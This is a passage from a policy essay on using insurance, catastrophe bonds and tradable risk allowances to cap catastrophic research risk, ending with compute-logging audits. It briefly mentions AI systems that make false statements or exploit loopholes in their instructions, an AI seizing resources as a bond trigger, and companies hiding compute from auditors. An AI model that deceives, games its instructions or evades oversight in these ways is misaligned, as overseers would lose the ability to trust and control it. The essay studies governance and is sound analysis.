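In an exchange with a commenter, the author considered whether Bob could defeat the scheme by buying all his own contracts. Bob would then be paying himself, and the arrangement would revert to ordinary insurance. The author conceded that this might break the scheme and suggested a tiny sales tax. A 1 percent tax on all 100 lots, which together cost $500, would cost Bob $5, about a tenth of his premium. The author also thought Bob would want to sell to Carol anyway, since he expects to gain from it, but had no good answer to why the law should then require him to.

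One possible answer is that an insurer may not believe its own price. Suppose Bob privately agrees with Carol about the risk but charges $51 to win the business, reckoning that a disaster would bankrupt him in any case. He would then want to keep the contracts out of Carol's hands. The commenter's repair deals with this better than a tax does. Whenever Bob offered Alice a policy at some rate, he would have to offer other insurers at least as much synthetic risk at higher rates. A price that was too low would then expose him to large bets from anyone who knew better. (The contracts would also give Carol a reason to make Alice drop the camera.)

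The commenter pointed out that selling risk to Carol leaves Bob owing more if the camera breaks, so he might have to put the extra money in escrow. Insurance would then include a cost that depends more on interest rates than on the danger. The commenter didn't expect this to matter much when the chance of a payout is above 1 percent, but for most research projects the chance is far lower. The flu experiment described earlier had a 0.3 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $300 million. An insurer would have to post an additional $100 billion to back the synthetic risk. At a net cost of 2 percent, tying up that money for a year would cost $2 billion.

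Even then, correcting a small probability would earn a trader very little. If D is the damage and g is the gap between the insurer's estimate and the trader's, her expected profit from the contracts on offer is:

expected profit = D × g² / 2

For the camera, this is $1,000 × 0.04² / 2, or 80 cents. For a $100 billion pandemic, a trader who discovered that the risk was 200 in a million rather than 100 would expect to make $500. The paper notes that a regulator could choose a different schedule of prices. If the insurer offered all the contracts at prices between zero and 1,000 in a million, the same discovery would be worth $500,000. The regulator would have to know roughly what the true risk was before choosing such a schedule.

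The author called the idea "half-baked" and said it did not solve the problem he cared about most. He wanted a market that could help decide whether to let someone train an AI they were fairly sure would be safe, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. He considered selling permits for three training runs a year, but objected that they would go to whoever expected the largest profit rather than whoever seemed least likely to fail. Another option was to make each developer buy the approval of six of eleven voters. This would favor projects that looked safer, but it would not move money from bad forecasters to good ones. In the end he recommended ordinary liability and insurance, along with bets on questions that will be settled soon, such as the outcome of a copyright lawsuit against an AI company.

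### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors already take on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. Say an insurer fears a hurricane that would cost more than it can pay. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the money in safe assets such as Treasury bills. The investors receive the interest on those assets plus a fee from the insurer, called the spread. If a hurricane meets the conditions written into the bond, an event called the trigger, the insurer takes some or all of the investors' money. Otherwise, the investors get it back after a few years.

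In January 2026, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, and Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, proposed in AI Frontiers that AI developers issue such bonds. Governments could require the bonds as a condition of developers' licenses. Weil and Reti discuss three kinds of trigger, all of which already exist for natural disasters.

| Trigger | For a hurricane | For AI | Main difficulty for AI |
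|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's own losses | Claims that the insurer pays | Damages that a court orders the developer to pay | Courts may take years |
| Losses across the industry | Claims that all insurers pay | All losses attributed to AI | Developers share the cost of one company's carelessness |
| A measurement | Wind speed | An AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources | The measurement may not match the damage |

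A bond could also combine triggers. For example, a measured technical failure might move the money into escrow, and a court ruling might then release it to the victims.

Catastrophe bonds seldom rely on measurements alone. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), bonds triggered by the issuer's own losses made up 81 percent of the money raised that quarter, and bonds triggered by measurements about 3 percent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes the absence of AI catastrophe bonds to the lack of an accepted measurement. For instance, an outage at an AI provider is easy to observe but may not match what insurers have to pay. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that a market in such bonds might develop after AI causes society-wide harm.

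A reader of the proposal raised cases that any trigger would have to settle. An AI might keep its money in the name of a person who did whatever it wanted, or several AI systems from different companies might cause a disaster together. Someone might use an AI to obtain a biological weapon and then release it without the AI's help.

### What a fair yield would be

Suppose a developer issues $100 million of bonds for one year, with a 2 percent chance that investors lose everything. Treasury bills pay 4 percent, so an investor who bought $100 million of them would certainly have $104 million at the end of the year. The bonds have to pay $106.1 million in the 98 percent of cases without a disaster to be worth as much on average. The bills inside the bond supply $4 million of the interest and the developer supplies the other $2.1 million. In general, if p is the chance of losing everything and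 r is the interest on safe assets:

fair spread = p × (1 + r) / (1 − p)

In practice, investors demand more than this because they dislike large losses and may not trust the estimate of p. Bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 had an average spread of 6.63 percent and an expected loss of about 2.9 percent a year. The ratio of spread to expected loss, which Artemis calls the multiple, averaged 2.29.

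| How investors price a 2 percent expected loss | Spread | Yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fair on average | 2.1% | $2.1 million |
| At the average multiple in spring 2026 (2.29) | 4.6% | $4.6 million |
| At the average multiple in spring 2023 (4.82) | 9.6% | $9.6 million |
| At the multiple AI Frontiers expects for AI (4 to 6) | 8–12% | $8–12 million |

AI Frontiers' range of 10 to 14 percent counts the expected loss twice, because the multiple already includes it. On its figures, five leading developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Under Artemis' definition of the multiple, the same payments would support roughly $420 million to $625 million.

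### Linking the yield to safety

A bond with a fixed spread would give a developer no reason to become safer once investors had bought it. Reti and Weil would therefore add a surcharge that rises and falls with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety. The score would draw on outside audits and on tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, run by organizations such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish more about their risks and safeguards before investors would buy.

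How much this changes a developer's behavior depends on how many bonds it has to issue. Suppose a better score lowered the spread from 12 to 8 percent. On $100 million of bonds, the developer would save $4 million a year, so the $200 million safety measure in the earlier insurance example would take 50 years to pay for itself. On $5 billion of bonds, it would take one year, but Reti and Weil expect the whole market to reach at most $5 billion within a few years.

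A related proposal, for AI risk bonds, would let each developer choose which failure its bond covers. The developer would have to state that failure, and if it occurred, the money would go directly to the victims. The proposal is aimed at present-day systems, which may persistently make false statements or exploit loopholes in their instructions. Its designers argue that nobody can list all such failures in advance and that any official list would soon be out of date.

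In the model behind this proposal, an AI system's impact on the world is a random amount that may be good or bad. Auditors rate the average impact, μ, and how unpredictable the impact is, s. Investors lose their money if the impact turns out worse than a threshold, τ, and the chance of this is:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(μ − τ)/s</sup>)

The designers prove that investors accept a lower yield if the average impact improves. Investors also do so if the system becomes more predictable, provided they expect its impact to be better than the threshold. The table shows both effects with invented figures in billions of dollars, using the fair-spread formula and a safe interest rate of 4 percent.

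| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance that investors lose | Fair spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3.08 | −10 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Better average impact | 4 | 3.08 | −10 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| More predictable system | 2 | 2.5 | −10 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Weaker trigger | 2 | 3.08 | −20 | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The last row shows a flaw in the design. The developer saves most by changing the contract so that the bond pays only after $20 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, which makes nobody safer. Investors lose money when the trigger is met, so they should prefer a trigger that is almost never met, although the designers expect them to demand higher yields for narrow triggers. Investors do have reason to object to a vague trigger, because they can't tell what they are risking. A regulator that required these bonds would have to set the trigger itself, or at least set a minimum.

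### A small market for very large losses

In late November 2026, Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* put the value of all outstanding catastrophe bonds at $67.6 billion. The table compares this with the losses in earlier examples.

| Loss | Share covered by $500 million of AI bonds | Share covered by $5 billion of AI bonds | Share covered by every existing catastrophe bond |
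|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 68% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| $10 trillion | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.7% |

The last column is only for comparison. Investors have already committed that money to covering other disasters, mostly American storms, so AI bonds would need new money. The largest bond of the second quarter of 2026, for the insurer State Farm, raised $1.5 billion, and the average one raised $236 million. A first AI bond of $500 million would therefore be large for this market but tiny compared with the possible damage.

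Indirect losses would widen the gap. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars, partly because insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after September 11.

Raising far more money would be expensive because investors must provide every dollar of cover in advance, whereas an insurer with many unrelated clients can promise more than it holds. Covering a $1 trillion disaster with bonds would require $1 trillion in safe assets. Even at a spread of 2 percent, developers would pay $20 billion a year, while the expected loss would be $1 billion if the chance of the disaster was 0.1 percent. In return, the money would certainly be available after a disaster, which might bankrupt an insurer. Trout and colleagues see bonds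 as one source of cover for the largest risks, alongside government guarantees and an insurer owned by the developers.

### Whether investors could judge the risk better

Reti and Weil expect investors to form their own view of each developer and to compare yields across companies. A fund can sell its bonds as soon as it hears bad news, and everyone else would take the falling price as a warning. By contrast, an insurer's premium may stay the same until the policy is renewed. Reti and Weil add that if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, developers or regulators might have underestimated the danger.

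Investors in hurricane bonds can rely on decades of records, including more than 75 years of figures on American catastrophes from the data company Verisk. Investors in AI bonds would have no such history, so they would depend heavily on the safety index or the auditors. Bond prices would then mostly repeat these assessors' estimates, adjusted for investor demand. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require regular tests of their clients' AI systems and to help fix any problems. A fund with a small share of a bond would be less able to do this.

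The correction for investors' appetite can be large. Between spring 2023 and spring 2026, the average multiple fell by more than half, mainly because investors were competing harder for bonds. Multiples also vary with the size of the risk, and some bonds with an expected loss below 1 percent still had multiples above 10. A regulator who saw a spread of 5 percent would infer a yearly risk of about 2.2 percent at a multiple of 2.29, but only 0.5 percent at a multiple of 10. The developer would need 22,000 one-in-a-million allowances in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

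AI bonds would also tend to lose money when their owners' other investments did. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but a disaster caused by AI would probably bring down the shares of AI companies, which many of the same investors own. So they would want a higher yield, even if the disaster was no more likely than a hurricane. AI Frontiers suggests that funds could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

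The risk of extinction, by contrast, would not raise the yield, because investors who held Treasury bills instead would lose their money too, just as the lender in a prepaid bet would lose a bank deposit. One reader of the proposal objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts, measurements or industry to trigger a payment. Reti and Weil argue that the safety standards behind the index would also make extinction less likely, but the yield could not measure how much less likely.

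Selling a bond, like selling insurance, favors optimists. Suppose a developer offers $500 million of bonds at a spread of 8 percent. Most funds think the chance of losing everything is 15 percent a year and stay away, but a few think it is 2 percent and have $500 million between them, so the bonds sell out. Like Carol, the funds that stayed away earn nothing from declining, even if they are right. They could profit if someone sold them synthetic cover with the same trigger as the bonds. At 8 cents per dollar of cover, they would expect to gain 7 cents, and their buying would push the price up. The developer would pay more only if its contract tied the spread to that price, just as Alice would pay more only if her premium were tied to the price of the contracts on her camera.

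## Issuing and trading the allowances

Once an assessor, market or insurer has estimated the risk, a laboratory knows how many allowances it needs. The regulator still has to decide whether to sell the allowances or give them away, how long they last, and who may buy them. Governments have little experience with such choices outside environmental policy. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, finds only isolated examples of other tradable permissions, including taxi licenses, liquor licenses and airport landing slots.

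### Three laboratories and 55 allowances

Suppose one allowance covers one unit of assessed risk, equal to 0.01 percentage points a year, or 100 in a million. This is a hundred times as much as an allowance covered in the earlier examples. Laboratory A plans research assessed at 50 units, B at 40 and C at 10, which together would create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a year. The regulator issues 55 allowances, so the laboratories have to cut 45 units between them.

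Each further unit costs more to cut than the one before. The marginal cost, in millions of dollars, is 4 times the number of units already cut at A and C, and equal to that number at B. After cutting 10 units, A would pay about $40 million for the next one and B about $10 million. The total cost of cutting x units, also in millions of dollars, is 2x² at A or C and x²/2 at B.

The regulator could simply order everyone to cut 45 percent. A would then pay $90 million for its last unit and B only $18 million. If B cut one more unit and sold the spare allowance to A for a price in between, both would gain. They would keep trading until the last unit cost the same at every laboratory. At a price of p, A and C each cut p/4 units and B cuts p units, so:

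p/4 + p + p/4 = 45, which gives p = 30

| Laboratory | Planned risk | Allowances with equal percentage cuts | Cost of those cuts | Allowances after trading | Cost of those cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 27.5 | $1,012.5 million | 42.5 | $112.5 million |
| B | 40 | 22 | $162 million | 10 | $450 million |
| C | 10 | 5.5 | $40.5 million | 2.5 | $112.5 million |
| Total | 100 | 55 | $1,215 million | 55 | $675 million |

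Trade settles at $30 million an allowance. It saves $540 million, or 44 percent, and leaves the total assessed risk at 55.

### What trading does to a mistaken estimate

Now suppose the assessor's estimate of the risk at A is half the true risk, and the estimates for B and C are correct.

| | True risk at A | True risk at B | True risk at C | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 55 | 22 | 5.5 | 82.5 |
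| After trading | 85 | 10 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

Both totals are well above the intended 55, but trading makes the error worse. It moves 15 allowances to A, and each transfer lowers true risk at B or C by one unit and raises it at A by two.

A buys allowances because its risk is understated. When A cuts one unit of assessed risk, it removes two units of true risk. Measured by true risk, A and B have identical costs, and either could remove 15 units for $112.5 million. Yet A removes only 15 units while B removes 30, because A gets credit for only half of the risk it removes. Understating a laboratory's risk makes its safety work look like a poor investment, so the laboratory does less of it and buys allowances instead.

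Trading can also reduce the damage from an error. If the assessor had missed half of the danger at B instead, the true total would be 65 with trading and 77 without, because B sells allowances. If it had missed half of the danger everywhere, the total would be 110 in both cases. A regulator that suspects all its estimates are too low by the same factor can issue fewer allowances. Errors that differ between laboratories are harder to correct, because the regulator doesn't know which laboratory's allowances cover too much risk.

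In the example with the error at A, trading saves $540 million but adds 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe. This is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would cost less than $360 billion. If it would cost $10 trillion, the expected harm from the extra risk is $15 billion.

The design therefore depends on comparing projects accurately before letting them trade. Two flu laboratories that the same assessor has examined by the same method could probably trade freely. Trades between a flu laboratory and an AI company are riskier, because their estimates may be wrong by very different factors. The regulator could ban such trades, or make the buyer hand in extra allowances if its estimate is less certain. It could also reassess any laboratory that wants to buy many allowances, since one possible reason for wanting them is that its risk has been understated.

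### Selling the allowances or giving them away

In a competitive market, the laboratories end up with 42.5, 10 and 2.5 allowances however the regulator first distributes them, but the method of distribution determines who pays. The table includes both the cost of cutting risk and the money spent on allowances or earned from selling them.

| | Free allowances for 55 percent of planned risk | Auction at $30 million each |
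|---|---|---|
| Cost to A | $562.5 million (buys 15) | $1,387.5 million |
| Cost to B | $90 million (sells 12) | $750 million |
| Cost to C | $22.5 million (sells 3) | $187.5 million |
| Government revenue | $0 | $1,650 million |

Bornstein and Bedi explain that several of the largest carbon markets normally give allowances away because governments fear that companies would otherwise move to places with laxer rules. They expect that AI companies would move too, and call this "AI leakage". If the risk is a global catastrophe, leakage would defeat the purpose of the cap, because a laboratory that moved abroad would endanger the same people. Free allowances discourage moving only if a laboratory stops receiving them when it leaves, since otherwise it could sell them and move anyway.

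The simplest way to give allowances away is grandfathering. A company receives γ × H allowances, where H is its past emissions and γ is a fraction that the government lowers over time. This rewards the companies that took the most risk in the past. Using planned risk instead, as in the table, rewards companies for exaggerating their plans. If A claimed to be planning 70 units rather than 50, it would receive 32.1 allowances instead of 27.5, and the extra allowances would be worth $137.5 million.

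A benchmark like the one in Bornstein and Bedi's formula avoids some of this by tying allowances to output. Carbon markets set their benchmarks at, for example, 90 percent of the average company's efficiency or the level of the most efficient tenth of companies. For research, the regulator might give developers a fixed number of allowances per unit of computing power, so that safer developers would have some left to sell. But a company could then earn more allowances by doing more computing.

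Auctions don't reward anyone for past risk, and they seem to distribute allowances better in practice. In *An experimental study of auctions versus grandfathering to assign pollution permits* (Goeree, Palmer and colleagues, 2010), participants played companies with high or low emissions. When high emitters received free permits, they kept too many of them, although in theory trading should have corrected this. Companies also raised their product prices to reflect the value of their free permits, and so made windfall profits. In the auctions, low emitters won most of the permits and consumers were better off.

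The government can also spend the revenue. Christoph would use it for audits and safety evaluations in countries that cannot yet carry them out. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a more ambitious scheme, Plan A, in which countries cap the production of robots and computing power and sell permits to the highest bidders. Companies could trade the permits, and the state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that funds a universal basic income, but adds that the permits would be harder to evade than the tax because companies have to buy them before building the machines. However, Plan A's permits limit the number of machines rather than the assessed risk.

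Dividing a cap between countries raises the same problem as dividing it between laboratories. In Plan A's scenario, the United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for each robot costs about $200,000. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, there is no obvious way for the United States and China to agree on their shares. Equal shares per person would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to shares based on how many robots each country already has.

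### An auction with three bidders

In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many allowances it would buy at each price, and everyone pays the price at which demand equals supply. If the three laboratories bid honestly, that price is $30 million. But A wants 77 percent of the allowances at that price, so it can push the price down by asking for fewer.

A can do even better by staying away from the auction. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) describes this tactic for large buyers. B and C want only 50 of the 55 allowances, so without A they get them all for nothing. A can then buy from them. If B and C accept the going price, A does best to buy 36.4 allowances at $25.1 million each. Its total cost falls from $1,387.5 million to $1,284 million, but the cost of cutting risk across all three laboratories rises from $675 million to $763 million. *Auctioning Emission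 Permits with Market Power* (Alvarez and André, 2016) similarly finds that, under specific assumptions, a dominant company always gets fewer permits at auction than it would if the overall cost were minimized. A minimum auction price would make staying away less profitable.

Montero proposes refunding part of the payment, so that each bidder pays only the cost its allowances impose on the others. If A were absent, B and C would not have to cut anything. Because A takes 42.5 allowances, they have to spend $562.5 million on cuts, so A pays that amount.

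| Laboratory | Payment at $30 million an allowance | Refund | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,275 million | $712.5 million | $562.5 million |
| B | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| C | $75 million | $2.5 million | $72.5 million |

A laboratory's bid affects how many allowances it gets, but the rate it pays depends only on what others bid, so it gains nothing by hiding how much it wants them. The government gives up about half of its revenue in refunds to achieve this. The refunds do not correct an understated risk, however, because honest bids show only what allowances are worth to a laboratory.

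Montero calculated the effect of such an auction on a very small market of three paper mills and two wastewater plants on the Bío-Bío River in Chile. A uniform pollution standard would cost them $11.7 million a year, but with the auction they would spend $3.8 million on reducing pollution and $2.5 million on permits, before any further refunds.

Together, two sets of experiments favor auctions with sealed bids and a uniform price. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) found that sealed-bid auctions raised more money than a "clock" auction, in which the price goes up in rounds. The rounds seemed to make it easier for bidders to collude. *Price Discovery in Emissions Permit Auctions* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2011) tested how well prices followed unannounced changes in demand. Prices followed these changes fairly well in uniform-price auctions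 and worst in auctions where each winner paid its own bid.

### Saving, expiry and resale

If allowances expire at the end of the year, one buyer's decision can sharply change the price in a market with three buyers. If B cancels its project, A and C have to cut only 5 units between them, and the price falls from $30 million to $10 million. If A cancels instead, B and C need only 50 of the 55 allowances, and the price falls to zero, as it did in the European carbon market when too many allowances were about to expire.

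Banking, or saving allowances for later years, would help to prevent such a collapse. But a laboratory that banks allowances is in effect trading with its future self, so a mistaken estimate can do the same damage as before. If a laboratory saves 10 allowances in a year when its risk is assessed accurately and uses them in a year when the assessor underestimates its risk by half, those allowances cover 20 units of true risk. A company therefore has a good reason to save allowances if it expects assessors to underestimate the risk of its next AI system.

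Banking also changes who can manipulate the price. Montero simulated a market with one large company and many small ones. The two sides had equal emissions and costs, but one side started with all the spare permits.

| Who starts with the spare permits | Effect on the opening price | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The large company | 55 percent higher | 28 percent |
| The small companies | 4 percent lower | 7 percent |

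A large seller can keep the price high by releasing its allowances slowly, but a large buyer has much less power because small companies expect the price to rise and would rather wait than sell cheaply. In *Market Power in a Storable-good Market*, Liski and Montero find that a large company has no market power unless its initial share exceeds a critical level. A regulator that allows banking should therefore avoid giving any laboratory many more allowances than it will use.

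Partial banking would be a reasonable compromise. If laboratories could carry over at most a tenth of a year's allowances, the total assessed risk in any one year could not exceed 60.5 units.

If allowances can be resold, a laboratory can sell those it no longer needs, and one whose project turns out riskier than expected can buy more. But with few traders, there may be little resale. Wisconsin let paper mills and municipal wastewater plants on the Fox River trade pollution rights in the early 1980s, and Montero reports only one documented trade, despite large potential savings. Competing laboratories might be even more reluctant to trade, since a request for allowances could reveal their plans. The regulator could hold a resale auction every few months in which sellers would not know who was buying.

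### The most profitable bidder or the safest

The forum writer who proposed the bet on Alice's camera objected that permits for AI training runs would go to the most profitable bidder rather than the safest. A careless company might even outbid a careful one because it spent less on safety. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a related problem among AI agents, where thorough safety checks put an agent at a disadvantage against less careful ones by making it slower and more expensive to run.

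Charging by risk answers much of this objection. Suppose one project would earn $900 million with an assessed risk of 50 units, and another would earn $600 million with a risk of 5 units. If each project needed a single permit regardless of risk, the first could outbid the second. If each needed one allowance per unit of risk, the first could pay at most $18 million per allowance and the second $120 million. At a price of $30 million per allowance, only the second would go ahead.

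Allowances go to the projects with the most profit per unit of assessed risk. Christoph expects trading to direct computing power to its "highest-value uses", but a company bids according to what it can earn, which may differ greatly from what the public gains. If C were a public health laboratory studying vaccines, most of the benefit of its work would go to people who never paid it. Trading would leave it with allowances for only a quarter of its planned risk, even if its research were worth more to the public than anything A does. The government could give C a grant to buy allowances, which would shift research toward C without raising the cap.

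Overconfident companies would also bid too much, for the same reason that the winner of an oil auction tends to overpay. As long as the assessments are right, overbidding wastes money and crowds out better projects but doesn't raise the total risk.

The writer also proposed an alternative that would require a developer to buy six votes from a panel of eleven. Suppose the members ask for $10 million, $20 million and so on up to $110 million, depending on how dangerous they think the project is. The developer buys the six cheapest votes for $210 million. The deciding vote belongs to the member with the median price, so one optimist could not approve a project alone, which would protect against the unilateralist's curse.

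But the panel rewards leniency, whether or not it is justified. The five most worried members earn nothing even if they are right, and the six who sold their votes lose nothing if the project ends in disaster. Members might also learn to ask for less so that developers would choose them more often. The regulator could withhold their fees for several years and cancel them after an accident, but that would teach members little about disasters expected once in a thousand years. The panel also does not limit the number of projects, so it could at most serve as an extra check before a laboratory could buy allowances.

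### Hoarding, new entrants and collusion

A company may buy allowances to keep them from its competitors. Suppose the regulator has given A, B and C free allowances for 55 percent of their planned risk. B and C would each sell even their last allowance for $40 million, because at that price they would gain more by shutting down their research than by continuing it. A could therefore buy all 27.5 of their allowances for $1.1 billion. It would use 50, leave 5 idle, and have no competitors. This would cost A $537.5 million more than trading normally. The extra cost would be lower if A values the research it would no longer have to cut in some other way, and higher if B and C guessed its plan and held out for a higher price. A company that expects to dominate a huge industry might consider that cheap.

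Assessed risk would fall to 50 units if A did this. But if A's true risk were twice the assessed level, the true total would be 100 units, even higher than after ordinary trading.

A limit on holdings would help protect against both a monopoly and a bad risk estimate, but it would give up some of the savings from trading. Suppose no laboratory may hold more than 60 percent of the allowances, or 33. If A holds 33, B and C share the other 22, and the total cost of cutting risk is $892 million instead of $675 million. If the assessor has missed half of the danger at A, the true total risk is 88 instead of 97.5.

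In theory, a company could profit by raising its rivals' permit costs, but the evidence from real markets is mixed. In the American sulfur dioxide market, four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no sign of manipulation. In southern California, power companies apparently used high permit prices to justify charging more for electricity. *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (2013) finds that large electricity companies' holdings in the first phase of the European carbon market were consistent with a strategy of inflating the permit price. It also shows that a dominant company may want to do this even if it receives no free permits, because a higher permit price can raise the price of what it sells. A market with three AI companies would be far more concentrated than any of these.

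Giving allowances only to existing laboratories would particularly disadvantage new ones, which would have to buy from companies that would rather not help a competitor. In an auction, new laboratories would pay the same price as everyone else. If a laboratory identical to C joined the auction in the example, the price would rise to $31.4 million and the newcomer would get 2.1 allowances. A regulator that gives allowances away could achieve something similar by setting aside a few for newcomers.

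The case for making it easy for new companies to enter is less clear. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a handful of AI companies could gain unchecked power over the rest of society. But more companies could intensify the race, and the cap would not limit the added danger if the assessor missed it.

Three laboratories could also collude at an auction. If they agreed to request only 42.5, 10 and 2.5 allowances, their requests would exactly match the supply and they could pay nothing. Competition law would normally forbid this, but they might coordinate without discussing it. The government would lose $1.65 billion, although the assessed risk would still be 55. The regulator might also wrongly conclude from the zero price that the cap was too loose and issue fewer allowances the next year, but that mistake would err on the side of safety.

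### Buyers close to bankruptcy

A company in financial trouble wants more allowances than a sound one with the same project. Stranlund and Zhang (2007), in *Bankruptcy Risk and the Performance of Tradable Permit Markets*, model a company whose profit depends on how many permits it uses and on luck. If things go badly enough, it goes bankrupt and loses only its own capital, however large its other losses are. It therefore ignores the outcomes in which it would go bankrupt and buys permits until:

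price of a permit = expected marginal profit × (1 + z)

Here z is the average effect of luck on profit in the outcomes the company survives. A sound company survives every outcome, so good and bad luck cancel out and z is zero. If a company might go bankrupt, the average leaves out the worst outcomes, so z is positive and each permit seems more valuable.

Suppose A's profit is equally likely to be 50 percent higher or 50 percent lower than expected, and A goes bankrupt if it is lower. Then z is 0.5, and A values each allowance at one and a half times its expected worth. Once the market has adjusted, the price is $31.8 million instead of $30 million.

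| Laboratory | Allowances if A is sound | Allowances if A might go bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| B | 10 | 8.2 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The total cost of cutting risk rises only from $675 million to about $687 million. The larger concern is that the extra allowances go to a company that could pay little of the damage if its project went wrong. A higher price may not deter that company. Stranlund and Zhang show that a struggling company that has to buy permits may use more of them when the price rises, because the added expense makes bankruptcy more likely and gives the company even less reason to consider bad outcomes.

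Free allowances reduce the problem because they are an asset that makes bankruptcy less likely. An auction may make it worse because every company starts with none. But if a regulator gave more free allowances to financially weak companies, all companies would have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties, and sound companies would object to subsidizing badly run competitors. Requiring buyers to hold enough capital or insurance seems more sensible for dangerous research, although it would keep out some small laboratories. Stranlund and Zhang had no data from real permit markets to test their model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

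A charge on risk would not avoid the problem. Stranlund and Zhang (2008) find that when some companies might go bankrupt, an emissions tax also distributes emissions cuts inefficiently. If enforcement is imperfect, total emissions rise as well, and the financially weakest companies break the rules the most.

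## Checking compliance and punishing evasion

A laboratory that is short of allowances can buy more, make its project safer, or hide part of what it does. If laboratories can easily get away with hiding work, the cap limits only the honest ones. An enforcer therefore has to find out what each laboratory is doing and ensure that laboratories lose more by cheating than they gain.

### What an enforcer has to observe

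How much the enforcer needs to see depends on what an allowance permits.

| One allowance permits | What the enforcer must observe |
|---|---|
| A quantity of computing power | Which chips the laboratory uses, and for how long |
| Computing power for one kind of work | The same, and what each job was for |
| Computing power weighted by a risk multiplier | The same, and how good the laboratory's safeguards are |
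| One project | Which projects exist, and where one ends and the next begins |
| A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe | Which models or viruses exist, what they can do, how the laboratory guards them, and what it plans to do next |

Computing power is the easiest quantity to check. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that regulators can estimate it before a training run and verify it afterward. A probability is the hardest to check, because the auditor has to know about models that the company has not announced. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access an auditor might have, from reading public documents to working inside the company. METR, a testing organization, has already had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic.

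Corruption is also harder to prove when the rule is about risk. A report on computing power is either true or false, so the records can expose an official who takes a bribe to overlook a forbidden training run. But if an assessor gives a friendly company a low risk estimate, nobody can show that the estimate was dishonest.

Even a regulator that issues probability allowances would have to track computing power. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. An assessor who examined every model she knew about would still miss one trained on those chips.

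### Logging every job

In November 2026, two of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project described how such tracking might work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for each AI company to publish regular reports on how it uses its computing power, and for an outside auditor to verify them.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, and on what kind of chip. For research jobs, it also records the code, the data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job launched.
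2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs were capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the share of computing power that went to each use, along with its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
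4. The auditor checks the report.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities research and 19 percent on serving customers. A government or the company itself could limit the research share. Dean and Larsen suggest a cap of 15 percent and estimate that imposing it in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

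According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm that the jobs she can see match the report and that there are no other jobs. The second task is harder because she cannot find omitted jobs in the company's own records. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company determined to mislead the auditor. With additional measures, they expect to limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

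That would still be far more accurate than any available estimate of catastrophic risk. Two groups of forecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of 167. But the 6 percent is a forecast about a system nobody has built, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading American AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. But an auditor has a reason to please the company that hires it. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they choose. Even independent investigators may need a company's help to pay for their work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes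 how OpenAI paid for the credits METR used to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging every company a fee to cover the cost.

### Random audits and the size of the fine

An enforcer does not have to catch every cheat. In the standard economic model of crime, which Van Winden and Ash (2012) write out formally, people compare what they would gain from an offense with the punishment they expect. Cheating does not pay if:

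chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If allowances cost $30 million each, as in the earlier example of three laboratories, laboratory A saves $300 million by hiding 10 units of risk. The chance of detection is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspector finds the hidden risk.

| Chance of an inspection | Chance that it finds the hidden risk | Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
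|---|---|---|---|
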